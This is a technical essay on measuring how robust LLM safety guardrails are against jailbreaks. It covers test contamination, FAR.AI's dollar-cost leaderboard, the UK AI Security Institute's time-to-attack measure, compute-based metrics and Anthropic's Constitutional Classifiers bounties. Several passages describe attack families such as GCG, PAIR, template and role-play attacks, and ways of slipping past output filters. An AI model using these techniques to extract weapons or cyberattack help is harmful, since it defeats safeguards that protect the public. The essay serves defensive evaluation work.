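The bank could hold out attacks by date, training its filter on frauds up to June and testing it on those from July on. It should keep all of one fraudster's messages in the same set. In the simulated-bank contest, one session accounted for almost half of the forbidden payments, and a random split would probably have put similar messages from that session in both the training and test sets.

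### Has the defence already seen the test?

Published attacks can end up in training data, whether or not the developers intend it. This is called contamination, and it can make a held-out test measure memorization of known attacks instead of robustness to new ones.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten openly available filters on about 1,300 messages from public sources and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate filter overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the public messages correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the gap may be due to contamination, meaning that public test messages were in the filter's training data.

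Two other differences between the sets make this hard to establish. At least 500 of the public messages were harmless, compared with 10 of the new ones. A filter that never flagged anything would therefore score at least 38% on the public messages and 7% on the new ones, a gap of at least 31 points without any contamination. The published totals imply that Qwen3Guard caught more than 80% of the harmful public messages and at most 36% of the harmful new ones, so the share of harmless messages does not explain everything. But many of the new messages presented harmful requests as research or corporate work, which may make them harder to recognise. To isolate the effect of contamination, a tester would need new messages that match the public ones in style and difficulty.

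Young recommends judging filters mainly by how well they generalise. The gap between a filter's performance on old and new messages is a poor measure of this by itself, since a filter that misses nearly every attack in both sets has almost no gap.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports a more extreme case. The detector ProtectAI v2 got a perfect F1 score on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on 200 requests from JailbreakBench, another public benchmark. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation, but the zero may only reflect a mismatch between the detector and the test. ProtectAI v2 was built to detect prompt injection, while the JailbreakBench requests are plain harmful and harmless ones. In Fomin's study, it also caught none of the plain harmful requests.

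### How a held-out set wears out

Maple and colleagues point out that when a benchmark's prompts and judges are public, developers can train against the prompts and optimise against the judges, which improves a system's score without making it more robust. They cite BenchRisk, an assessment that found that most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

A developer can also overfit to a private test set without reading any of it. Suppose attacks succeed on 20% of goals against each of 20 versions of a defence, and a private test of 100 goals returns only a score. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If they vary independently, the lowest of the 20 will be about 13%. A developer who releases that version and reports its score overstates its robustness without doing anything obviously dishonest. The tester can prevent this by limiting submissions or by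 retesting the chosen version on goals that no earlier version has faced.

Sending private prompts to a company's service reveals them to the company, which may keep a record. Testers can avoid this by running openly available models on their own machines.

Disclosing an attack to the developer ends its use as a held-out test even sooner. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, and the Rapid Response experiment showed how much a filter can gain from one example. After that, the reported attack is useful for checking that the fix still works, but it no longer tests generalisation. A developer who fixes every failure in a private set and retakes the same test may get a perfect score but remain just as vulnerable to the next family of attacks.

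Even a set that never leaks goes out of date as attackers change their methods. A private set of single messages would have shown the 2019 classifier improving but missed the weakness that appeared once the attackers could reply within a conversation.

### Private tests and reproducibility

Keeping test items private slows this wear, but it also stops other researchers from finding mistakes. Because Chouldechova and colleagues could read the requests used in an earlier comparison, they discovered that many of the "harmful" ones were harmless. JailbreakBench requires researchers to make the attacks they submit public, for reproducibility.

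MLCommons publishes the scoring rubric for its jailbreak benchmark and the judge's measured error rates, but withholds the attack prompts, the code and the names of the models that make up the judge. It keeps complete records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has already reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks. This allows some independent checking, though readers have to trust MLCommons to choose good reviewers. Employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, which build models themselves, helped write the benchmark. If a company's staff see the attacks, the company has to keep them from the people who train its models, or the attacks are no longer held out from that company.

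Private attacks may also be familiar to the defender. MLCommons takes its attacks from research papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions rather than inventing them. A developer may therefore have trained on every technique in the benchmark without knowing which ones it contains. In that case, only the particular prompts are new to the system, and a good result is evidence of robustness to new instances of known attacks.

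MLCommons' general safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts per language, split into a public practice set and a private official set. Anyone can inspect the practice set for badly chosen requests. If the two sets are equally hard, a system that does much better on the practice set has probably been tuned to it. Such a gap would be cleaner evidence of contamination than a difference in scores between messages of different styles.

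Testers can also rotate their test sets. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) proposes renewable benchmarks, in which testers generate fresh attack prompts for a list of harmful goals. The new prompts may be harder or easier than the old ones, so testers should run both editions on the same few systems before comparing scores across years. An old generator produces only new instances of existing attack families, so someone also has to keep adding new families.

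A third party could hold the attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks from researchers, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company. The clearinghouse could also keep private test sets, but this would conflict with its reporting role. Companies can train against a jailbreak once they are told about it, so it is no longer a held-out test, but withholding it leaves users exposed. When an attack yields real help with weapons, reporting it matters more than preserving the test, so the clearinghouse would have to plan for replacing the attacks it reports.

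Releasing a private set of attacks after a delay would let outsiders check old results. In traditional cybersecurity, researchers often waited a few months for a fix and then published what they had found. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Anthropic's reward programme for jailbreaks that elicit help with weapons forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after it has been resolved. A tester could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the private set before the test, then release the set once it is retired, so that anyone could confirm it had not been changed. Some attacks would have to stay under controlled access for longer, because developers cannot recall or patch every copy of an openly available model.

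## Robustness measured as the cost of finding an attack

One model writes a defamatory article about a public figure on the first request, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. If testers allow ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, use this example to argue that testers should measure how much effort an attack takes as well as how often it works. Security engineers have long rated systems by their work factor, the computing effort an attacker needs to break in. They can accept that a break is possible if it would take more computing than any realistic attacker has.

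### The expected cost of a first success

Suppose an attacker tries candidate jailbreaks one at a time. Each costs $c$ to test, and a share $q$ of them work. The attacker always pays for the first test, and with probability $1-q$ it fails and the search starts again. The expected cost $E$ therefore satisfies

$$E=c+(1-q)E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=\frac{c}{q}.$$

If a fraudster pays £2 to test each candidate attack on a bank's chatbot and one in 50 works, the expected cost of finding a working attack is £100, but the actual cost varies widely with luck. About 64% of such fraudsters will have succeeded by the time they have spent £100, and 13% will still have found nothing after spending £200.

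A defender can raise the cost of finding an attack by making fewer candidate attacks work or by making each attempt more expensive. If a bank doubled what it charges per message to its chatbot, finding a jailbreak would cost twice as much, even though the same attacks would still work.

The formula covers only the cost of the search. If a jailbreak costs $D$ to find and $r$ for each answer it extracts, then $m$ answers cost $D+mr$ in total. A jailbreak that costs £5,000 to find and 10p per answer is cheaper overall than one that costs nothing to find and £9 per answer if the attacker wants more than about 560 answers. The Best-of-N attack has no upfront cost but a higher cost per answer, because it starts a new search for every request. A universal jailbreak, which works on most requests in a domain, is more useful to someone who needs help with a long project.

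### FAR.AI's price list

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, launched a public ranking that gives the dollar cost of jailbreaking leading models. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) describes the method. The researchers started with 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Some, such as role-play, carry the harmful request, while others disguise it or add pressure to comply. The techniques combine into more than 100 million variants. The researchers drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 by hand.

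The 360 goals cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical requests for information that is dangerous in itself, and half state a harmful purpose plainly. A variant counts as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least three quarters of the 72 goals in at least one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each variant on eight goals per domain. If it succeeded on four of the eight, they tried it on 24 new goals, and if it succeeded on half of those, they tried it on all 72.

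| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one by random search | $58 | $278 | Estimated floor of $14,200 | Estimated floor of $14,200 |

For the two models that broke, FAR.AI divided its spending on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which amounts to $c/q$. The totals imply that testing a variant cost about $3.65 on Grok, where 6.3% of variants worked, and about $5 on Gemini, where 1.8% worked. Finding a universal jailbreak cost 4.8 times as much on Gemini as on Grok because jailbreaks were 3.5 times rarer and each test cost 1.4 times as much.

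In the technical report, $58 is the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok that is universal in at least one domain. Most of those found by random search worked in only one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology. The report therefore does not support the stronger claim in the announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 was enough to develop an attack that worked on Grok in every domain.

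The prices may also be too high, because the automated judge missed many successes. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those rates held for every variant, a jailbreak would have to succeed on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of successes, so even a jailbreak that always worked would score only about 67%. The miss rate must have been lower for some variants, because ten expert variants passed the biology test against the older Grok 4.3. Timm and colleagues argue that these errors do not affect comparisons between models. However, their sample contained successful jailbreaks of only two models, so they could not estimate how many the judge would miss on a Claude or GPT model.

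#### The Minimal Standard and what it leaves out

FAR.AI also uses the 67 techniques to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found variant of these techniques can reliably get it to help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. A model that fails is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop. Timm and colleagues designed the standard as a minimum, so a model that passes may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

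The standard leaves out attacks that search against the live target, such as GCG and Boundary Point Jailbreaking. Timm and colleagues judged these searches too expensive to run across so many variants and goals, though they note that they can be especially effective against the most robust systems. The test therefore omitted the attacks most likely to succeed against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI removed details of the successful jailbreaks from the public report, but governments, safety institutes, leading developers and established researchers can request the full version.

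The leaderboard includes no harmless requests. Anthropic's service blocked every plain harmful request before Claude Fable 5 produced any text, but the results don't show how many legitimate chemistry questions it would have blocked.

FAR.AI plans to add models as companies release them. The July prices do not cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which Gray Swan rates by the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

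### How FAR.AI estimated a price without finding a jailbreak

If no variant works, the measured $q$ is zero and $c/q$ is infinite. FAR.AI instead uses the largest $q$ that is reasonably compatible with the result. When a share $q$ of variants work, the chance that $n$ random ones all fail is $(1-q)^n$, or roughly $e^{-qn}$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$q=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 failures, the tester can be 95% confident that no more than 0.3% of variants work. At that rate, finding an attack would cost $c/q=cn/3$, a third of the cost of testing all 1,000. This floor depends on how much the tester spent, so ten times as many failures would produce a floor ten times as high for the same model.

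The floor, $c/q$, is an average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker will have to spend if a jailbreak exists. If 0.3% of variants worked, about 63% of attackers using this random search would succeed before spending that much. An attacker with a better search could succeed for far less.

The full formula replaces $c$ and $q$ with more detailed estimates:

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\cdot\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot\rho$$

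Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one request. The attacker screens each variant on $K_1=8$ requests, and a share $\bar s$ of variants pass. The attacker then tests each passing variant on a total of $K=103$ requests to confirm that it is universal. The weight $w_v$ is the estimated chance that variant $v$ passes both steps, so $\sum_v w_v/n$ takes the place of $q$. When no variant works, FAR.AI sets $\sum_v w_v$ to 3.

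The last factor, $\rho$, raises the measured robustness when the successful variants are near copies of one another. Timm and colleagues reason that ten versions of one trick expose less weakness than ten different tricks. This matters to a developer, who may be able to block all ten versions with one fix. But if an attacker draws variants at random, their similarity does not change the expected number of draws before the first success.

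The $14,200 figure is hard to interpret. It appears for every combination of model and domain in which no attack worked, including Grok 4.5 in biology. Grok's screening requests cost at most nine cents each, so the formula gives a lower bound of a few hundred dollars. The published figure therefore looks like a single ceiling for the whole experiment, not an estimate for each model.

FAR.AI varied the assumptions to see how much they mattered. The next table gives the median price across the five domains, depending on how thoroughly attackers screen variants before confirming them.

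| Requests used to screen each variant | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | $925 | $3,300 |
| 1 | $129 | $323 |
| 8 | $164 | $393 |
| 30 | $323 | $979 |

The ranking of models is fairly reliable, since Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini under every setting and no attack broke Claude or GPT. The dollar amounts are not reliable, because changing only the attacker's procedure can multiply them by seven or ten. The ranking of domains is also unstable because it depends on how the cost is calculated. Cyber was Grok's weakest domain by the simple average, at $24 per jailbreak, but the most expensive of the four domains that broke by the full formula, at $206, compared with $102 for chemical weapons.

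A stricter definition of "universal" lowers the estimated price because a higher success rate takes fewer requests to confirm, even though a more reliable jailbreak should be harder to find. By FAR.AI's formula, an attacker needs 103 requests to confirm a success rate of 75% but only 25 to confirm 90%. Much of the estimated price therefore comes from confirming that a jailbreak is universal, which a real attacker may not bother to do.

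### Hours of expert time

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures robustness by the working time needed to find an attack. The institute is a government body that tests leading models, often in partnership with their developers. Its experts pose as attackers and record how long they take to find a universal jailbreak. The first row below compares two leading systems released six months apart. The approximate times in the other rows come from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute's team.

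| Comparison | Less robust | More robust |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later system, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Same model, other harmful requests and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

In the first comparison, the experts broke the earlier system with an attack that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the later system. The institute credits improvements like this to extra layers of defence, such as models that monitor conversations, and to fixing known jailbreaks faster. In data from a public contest, more capable models were not much harder to break, and differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

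By late 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of similar models without safeguards. The time experts needed to find a jailbreak still distinguished strong defences from weak ones, although every system would have had the same result on a test of whether experts eventually succeeded.

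Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric". A single search can be lucky or unlucky. If an expert had the same chance of success in every minute, a system that took seven hours to break on average would take less than 11 minutes or more than 26 hours in about one test in 20. The 10-minute result is less likely to be luck, because the team already knew the attack. The team's skill also changes. Davies reports that the attackers develop more sophisticated methods each time the defenders make progress, so if a more experienced team takes seven hours, the defence may have improved more than the raw times indicate.

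#### Results since 2025

Experts still break new models within hours. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. FAR.AI later tried its 1,500 variants on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. The updates may explain some of the difference. The methods may also explain some of it, because the institute's experts could adapt their attacks to the results, while FAR.AI fixed its variants in advance.

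Tests of GPT-5.6 showed a similar contrast. According to security vendor Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety report, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it received, and the institute expected further testing to uncover similar methods. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol after those fixes and again found nothing.

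OpenAI also reports searching automatically for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, an older data-centre processor. At an assumed $1 an hour, that comes to more than $700,000, about 50 times FAR.AI's floor. The search found some jailbreaks of this kind, and OpenAI extended its safeguards to cover them. A developer with that budget finds weaknesses that a test costing a few thousand dollars would probably miss.

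OpenAI reports a refusal rate for its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, but not the time needed to find an attack. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This suggests that the model itself has become more robust, but it doesn't show how many hours an expert would now need to find a jailbreak, or how often Sol's filters would have caught the requests that Sol failed to refuse.

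Automating the search for attacks can make expert hours obsolete as a measure of robustness. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its own automated search, Boundary Point Jailbreaking. When a program can do the search, the attacker's cost depends less on skilled labour and more on the price of queries and computing.

### Computing effort

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the computation needed for an attack in floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. A model with $N$ parameters (learned numbers) needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens (words or pieces of words), so an 8-billion-parameter model uses about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, to write 250 tokens. The total for an attack includes the operations used by the target, any attacking model, the judge and any gradient calculations.

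Measuring the computation needed to find an attack makes very different attacks comparable. Of the three attacks tested, JailBroken needs the least computation because it puts the request into one of eight ready-made templates. PAIR requires running a second model, and GCG tries 128 strings at every step, which takes far more computation than filling in one template.

For each attack, they draw a risk-compute curve. The horizontal axis shows the average computation spent per goal, and the vertical axis shows the share of goals achieved. If $\hat R(\lambda)$ is the share achieved within $\lambda$ queries and $\bar C(\lambda)$ is the average computation used by then, the compute to 50% risk is

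$$C_{50}=\min_{\lambda}\{\bar C(\lambda):\hat R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\}.$$

The table gives this figure in TFLOPs for 200 HarmBench goals, with the success rate within ten queries in brackets.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, trained on example answers | Not reached (31%) | Not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu 3 8B, then trained on preferences | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
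| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3 4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

The Tulu 3 rows show that further training can reduce the compute needed to break a model. Achieving half of the goals with the templates took 52.4 TFLOPs against the model from the first training stage, but only 25.7 against the final version. The models are the same size, so the comparison is reasonably fair. A company that tested an intermediate version and released the final one would have overestimated the released model's robustness.

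Extra safety training made Qwen3 harder to break with PAIR and slightly harder with templates, but much easier with GCG. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. The safety training also protected some subjects better than others. With templates, the cost of reaching 50% risk was about five times higher for harassment, the highest category, than for cybercrime, the lowest.

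They conclude from the Qwen2.5 results that larger models resist GCG much better, because the computation needed for an attack rose 20-fold between the smallest model and the largest. But the largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes about 15 times as much computation. Most of the rise would have occurred even if both models had needed the same number of steps. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is harder to break. An attacker could instead use the templates, which broke the larger model using 22.8 TFLOPs.

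Attackers can also run the compute-intensive search on a smaller model instead of the target. The researchers ran GCG on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and sent the resulting strings to the much larger Qwen3 8B. The strings achieved 15% of the goals within ten queries. The success rate then levelled off, so more computation on the small model was unlikely to help.

These figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much compute an attack needs. By the paper's formula, one check in which its 8-billion-parameter judge reads about 2,000 tokens takes about 32 TFLOPs, more than several totals in the table. "Not reached" means only that the attack failed to reach 50% within ten queries, whereas Huang and colleagues had run GCG for 500 steps. None of the three attacks adapts to a particular defence, and the models are small compared with commercial ones.

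The attacks also take little computing time in absolute terms. The GCG experiments took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 goals, or one to three minutes per goal. Making such an attack take 20 times as long would slow a tester down but hardly deter a criminal.

### Attackers who do not pay for the search

All three measures estimate the cost for someone who starts without a working jailbreak. If $n$ people share one discovery, the average cost per person falls to $c/(qn)$, and for someone who copies it from a public forum the cost is almost zero. The institute's 10-minute result was close to this last case, since the experts only had to find and apply a known attack.

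Criminals can also buy access to a jailbroken model. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot marketed to cybercriminals that, according to research it reports, resells jailbroken access to Grok. The service publicly lists prices for five subscription tiers. Customers don't need to know how the jailbreak works, and the seller can spread the cost of finding a new jailbreak across all of them.

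Developers can limit copying by fixing jailbreaks quickly. Timm and colleagues adapted public techniques instead of reusing the original wording because they expected companies to have blocked widely shared prompts. A jailbreak that costs $5,000 to find and works for ten days costs $500 per day of use. If the developer blocks it after one day, that rises to $5,000, even though the next jailbreak is no harder to find. An operator should therefore measure how long jailbreaks survive as well as how much they cost to find.

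Discovery cost also doesn't measure what the attacker gains. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. Ratings would depend on how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it applies and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that took months to find could still be rated severe if anyone could paste it into a chat window.

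### Can a price stand in for the worst case?

If $C(A,u)$ is the expected cost for attacker $u$ to break system $A$, the worst case for the operator is the cheapest feasible attacker:

$$C^{*}(A)=\min_{u\in U}C(A,u)\ \le\ C(A,u')\quad\text{for every }u'\in U.$$

A measured price is therefore an upper bound on $C^{*}(A)$. If $U$ includes people with FAR.AI's toolkit, the cheapest attacker can break Grok 4.5 for an average of $58 or less. An attacker who chose variants as well as the expert did might pay less. The expert's variants were universal 77% of the time against Grok and 46% against Gemini, so this attacker would need one or two tries on average, while a random search needs 16 for Grok and 56 for Gemini. The prices exclude the expert's wages and the labour of building the toolkit, which an attacker starting from nothing would have to pay for.

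The $14,200 floor applies to only one method of search, so it is not a lower bound on $C^{*}(A)$. Ruling out every cheaper method is as hard as finding the worst user in any other test. Cipher designers face the same difficulty, but they have evidence from decades of public attempts to find shortcuts. Jailbreak defences change every few months, and few outsiders have studied any one version.

The cost of an attack also depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who needs only one answer does not need a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI sent Grok 4.5 each of 180 technical requests ten times without any jailbreak, and the model answered 15 of them at least once. For those 15, an attacker would have needed to pay for at most ten ordinary requests. FAR.AI also points out that someone whom one model refuses will probably try another, so the cost that matters to the public is the lowest among all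 models capable enough to help.

Price is most useful as a measure of robustness when attackers want money. The bank's prepared fraudster could take £1,000 from each of 50 accounts, or £50,000 in total. A jailbreak that cost £10,000 to find would be worth buying, but one that cost £100,000 would not, unless the fraudster could sell it or use it elsewhere. The bank could therefore protect itself by lowering the transfer limit as well as by strengthening the chatbot.

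People who want to build a weapon do not weigh the cost against a profit, and many organised groups could afford $14,200. For that kind of harm, the cost of finding an attack is useful mainly for comparing defences that the same team has tested with the same tools at about the same time. The operator still needs to know what happens once somebody has spent the money and found an attack.

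## What may be concluded when no attack succeeds

One confirmed success refutes a developer's claim that no feasible user can break its system. If every attack fails, the claim is still unproven, because an attack that nobody tried may work. The failures are evidence for the claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the testers were to find a weakness if there was one.

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the system has a weakness of the kind the testers are looking for, and let $s$ be the probability that they would find it if it existed. When they find nothing, Bayes' rule lowers the first probability to

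$$\frac{\pi(1-s)}{1-\pi s}.$$

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has a particular kind of weakness. The testers' failure to find one lowers this estimate to 9% if they would detect such a weakness nine times in ten, but only to 47% if they would detect it one time in ten.

### The rule of three

In the simplest kind of search, the tester draws attacks at random from a large collection. If all $n$ attacks fail, the tester can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that at most about $3/n$ of the collection works, which is about 0.1% after 3,000 failures. FAR.AI used this rule to estimate the cost of attacks it had not found.

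The attempts have to be independent. If 30 people each send 100 slight variations of a favourite trick and all of them fail, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent attempts than from 3,000, and up to about 10% of such tricks might still work.

The upper limit on the success rate also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those tested, and malicious users don't pick attacks at random. Suppose one attack in 100,000 works, and works every time. A tester who draws 3,000 at random will miss it 97% of the time and correctly report a success rate below 0.1%. But a user who finds that attack on a forum, or develops it by studying the system's refusals, will succeed on every attempt. If the pool of attacks leaves out a whole family, the limit doesn't apply to that family, however many attacks fail.

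### A private bounty that found no universal jailbreak

Anthropic has published several large tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, which are input and output filters trained on conversations that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a test of a prototype that protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers invited 405 of 800 applicants, through the bug-bounty company HackerOne, to look for one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part over two months. The researchers estimate that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

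An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from a model without safeguards. The researchers told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme, they also told them which submitted answers had passed and let them try once more. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in all.

None of the 113 reports was accepted as a universal jailbreak. Nine contained answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues counted only answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report had more than five. But the prototype was far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

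One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to an error in the surrounding software, which let through up to 128 tokens after the output filter flagged a reply. They reasonably don't count this against the classifiers, but the attack did work against the whole system, which is what real users face.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for a universal jailbreak, since a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert building a weapon needs reliable answers at many successive steps. In their simplified model, an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time, roughly matching their best participant, and partial information otherwise. If a process had ten steps that all needed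 detailed answers, the attacker would get all ten 0.6% of the time. But they assume the steps are independent and equally hard, and an attacker might fill some gaps from other sources, so Willison's objection is still reasonable.

### A public challenge that found one

Anthropic then opened a version of the system to everyone for a week. The figures for this public challenge come from Anthropic's web page about the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

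| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, of 13,960 users |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours by those 339 |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry for most of the programme | Automated grader during the test |
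| Rewards offered | Up to $15,000 per report | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight questions, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Total paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None accepted | One, and one borderline |

In the first five days of Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, nobody passed all eight questions, but four participants did in the last two days. If the challenge had ended on the fifth day, Anthropic would have had another null result. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the two winners without a universal or borderline-universal jailbreak used several different jailbreaks.

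Several changes could explain the different outcome. Participants learned much sooner from the grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to follow the instructions to find out. The questions were fewer and covered a single subject, so one trick was more likely to work on all of them. The cash prizes, which Anthropic announced on the third day, may have attracted more effort. The filters may also have been less strict. Anthropic had by then built a chemical-weapons version that raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points, but it did not specify in its account of the challenge which version it used.

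The two results can be reconciled without any of these changes. Applying the rule of three to hours of searching shows that the private bounty's 4,720 hours without a success are compatible with about one universal jailbreak every 1,600 hours. At that rate, the public challenge's 3,700 hours would produce two or three on average.

The grader also made mistakes. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of submissions for one question. Anthropic estimates that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had run again. Most affected participants resubmitted. In a test with fewer retries, the same fault could hide a success and produce a false null result.

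### Later versions and positive controls

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports bounties on four successive systems. The oldest had an output filter that read replies without the questions, so attackers could have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The exchange classifier reads the question and reply together. In the two-stage system, a filter that uses little compute selects the conversations that need a filter that uses more. The production system uses a probe of the model's internal states as the first filter.

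Each bounty had eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers, and as a universal jailbreak if it got the model to answer all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
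| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The four universal jailbreaks found in the oldest system serve as a positive control, because they show that the test can detect such jailbreaks. They also allow a rough estimate of $s$. Participants found one for every 174,000 attempts on that system. If the production system had been just as weak, they would have found none in 198,000 attempts about 32% of the time. Someone who initially thought the production system was equally likely to be as weak as the oldest one or to have no universal jailbreaks should therefore still give the first possibility a 24% chance.

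The fall from 13 high-risk vulnerabilities to one is not conclusive either. If such vulnerabilities were found at the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would yield one or none about 12% of the time. These calculations assume that attempts are independent and equally skilled, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and the bounty structure between some of the tests.

The null result for the two-stage system looks much stronger. If that system had been as weak as the oldest one, there would have been only a 4% chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Yet experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. The bounty was good evidence that its participants would find the two-stage system harder to break, but it could not rule out that better-equipped attackers would succeed.

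A positive control can also mislead if the developer has fixed the weaknesses that made the older system fail. Cunningham and colleagues designed the exchange classifier to stop the kinds of attack that had beaten its predecessor. Participants who had relied on those attacks might fail against the new system even if it had a different weakness. Testing several systems at once, as FAR.AI did, gives some protection against this. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that two models broke under the conditions that two others withstood.

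### Effort, incentives and knowledge

Total hours are a poor measure of how long each person persisted. The private bounty averaged about 26 hours per active participant, and the public challenge about 11 hours for each person who passed a question. Finding the universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. A hundred people who each give up after 20 hours could spend 2,000 hours in total and never find it.

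Rewards affect what testers look for. In the private bounty, an answer earned full credit once it reached half the detail of an unprotected model's, so participants had little reason to look for anything better. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that stronger incentives might have produced more powerful attacks. They also found that the best reports mostly exploited the grading, for example by asking a harmless-looking version of the question or getting the model to write very long answers that picked up points.

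The number of failed attempts is a poor measure of how hard testers pushed the filters. When Sharma and colleagues ran a random sample of the bounty's messages on a model with no safety training, only about 16% produced a harmful answer, probably because participants had changed the meaning of the questions. The rate was about 14% with ordinary safety training and 0.5% with both filters added. The filters clearly helped, but about 84% of the messages failed even without any defence. If the same share applied to the production system, only about 32,000 of its 198,000 attempts would have tested the filters.

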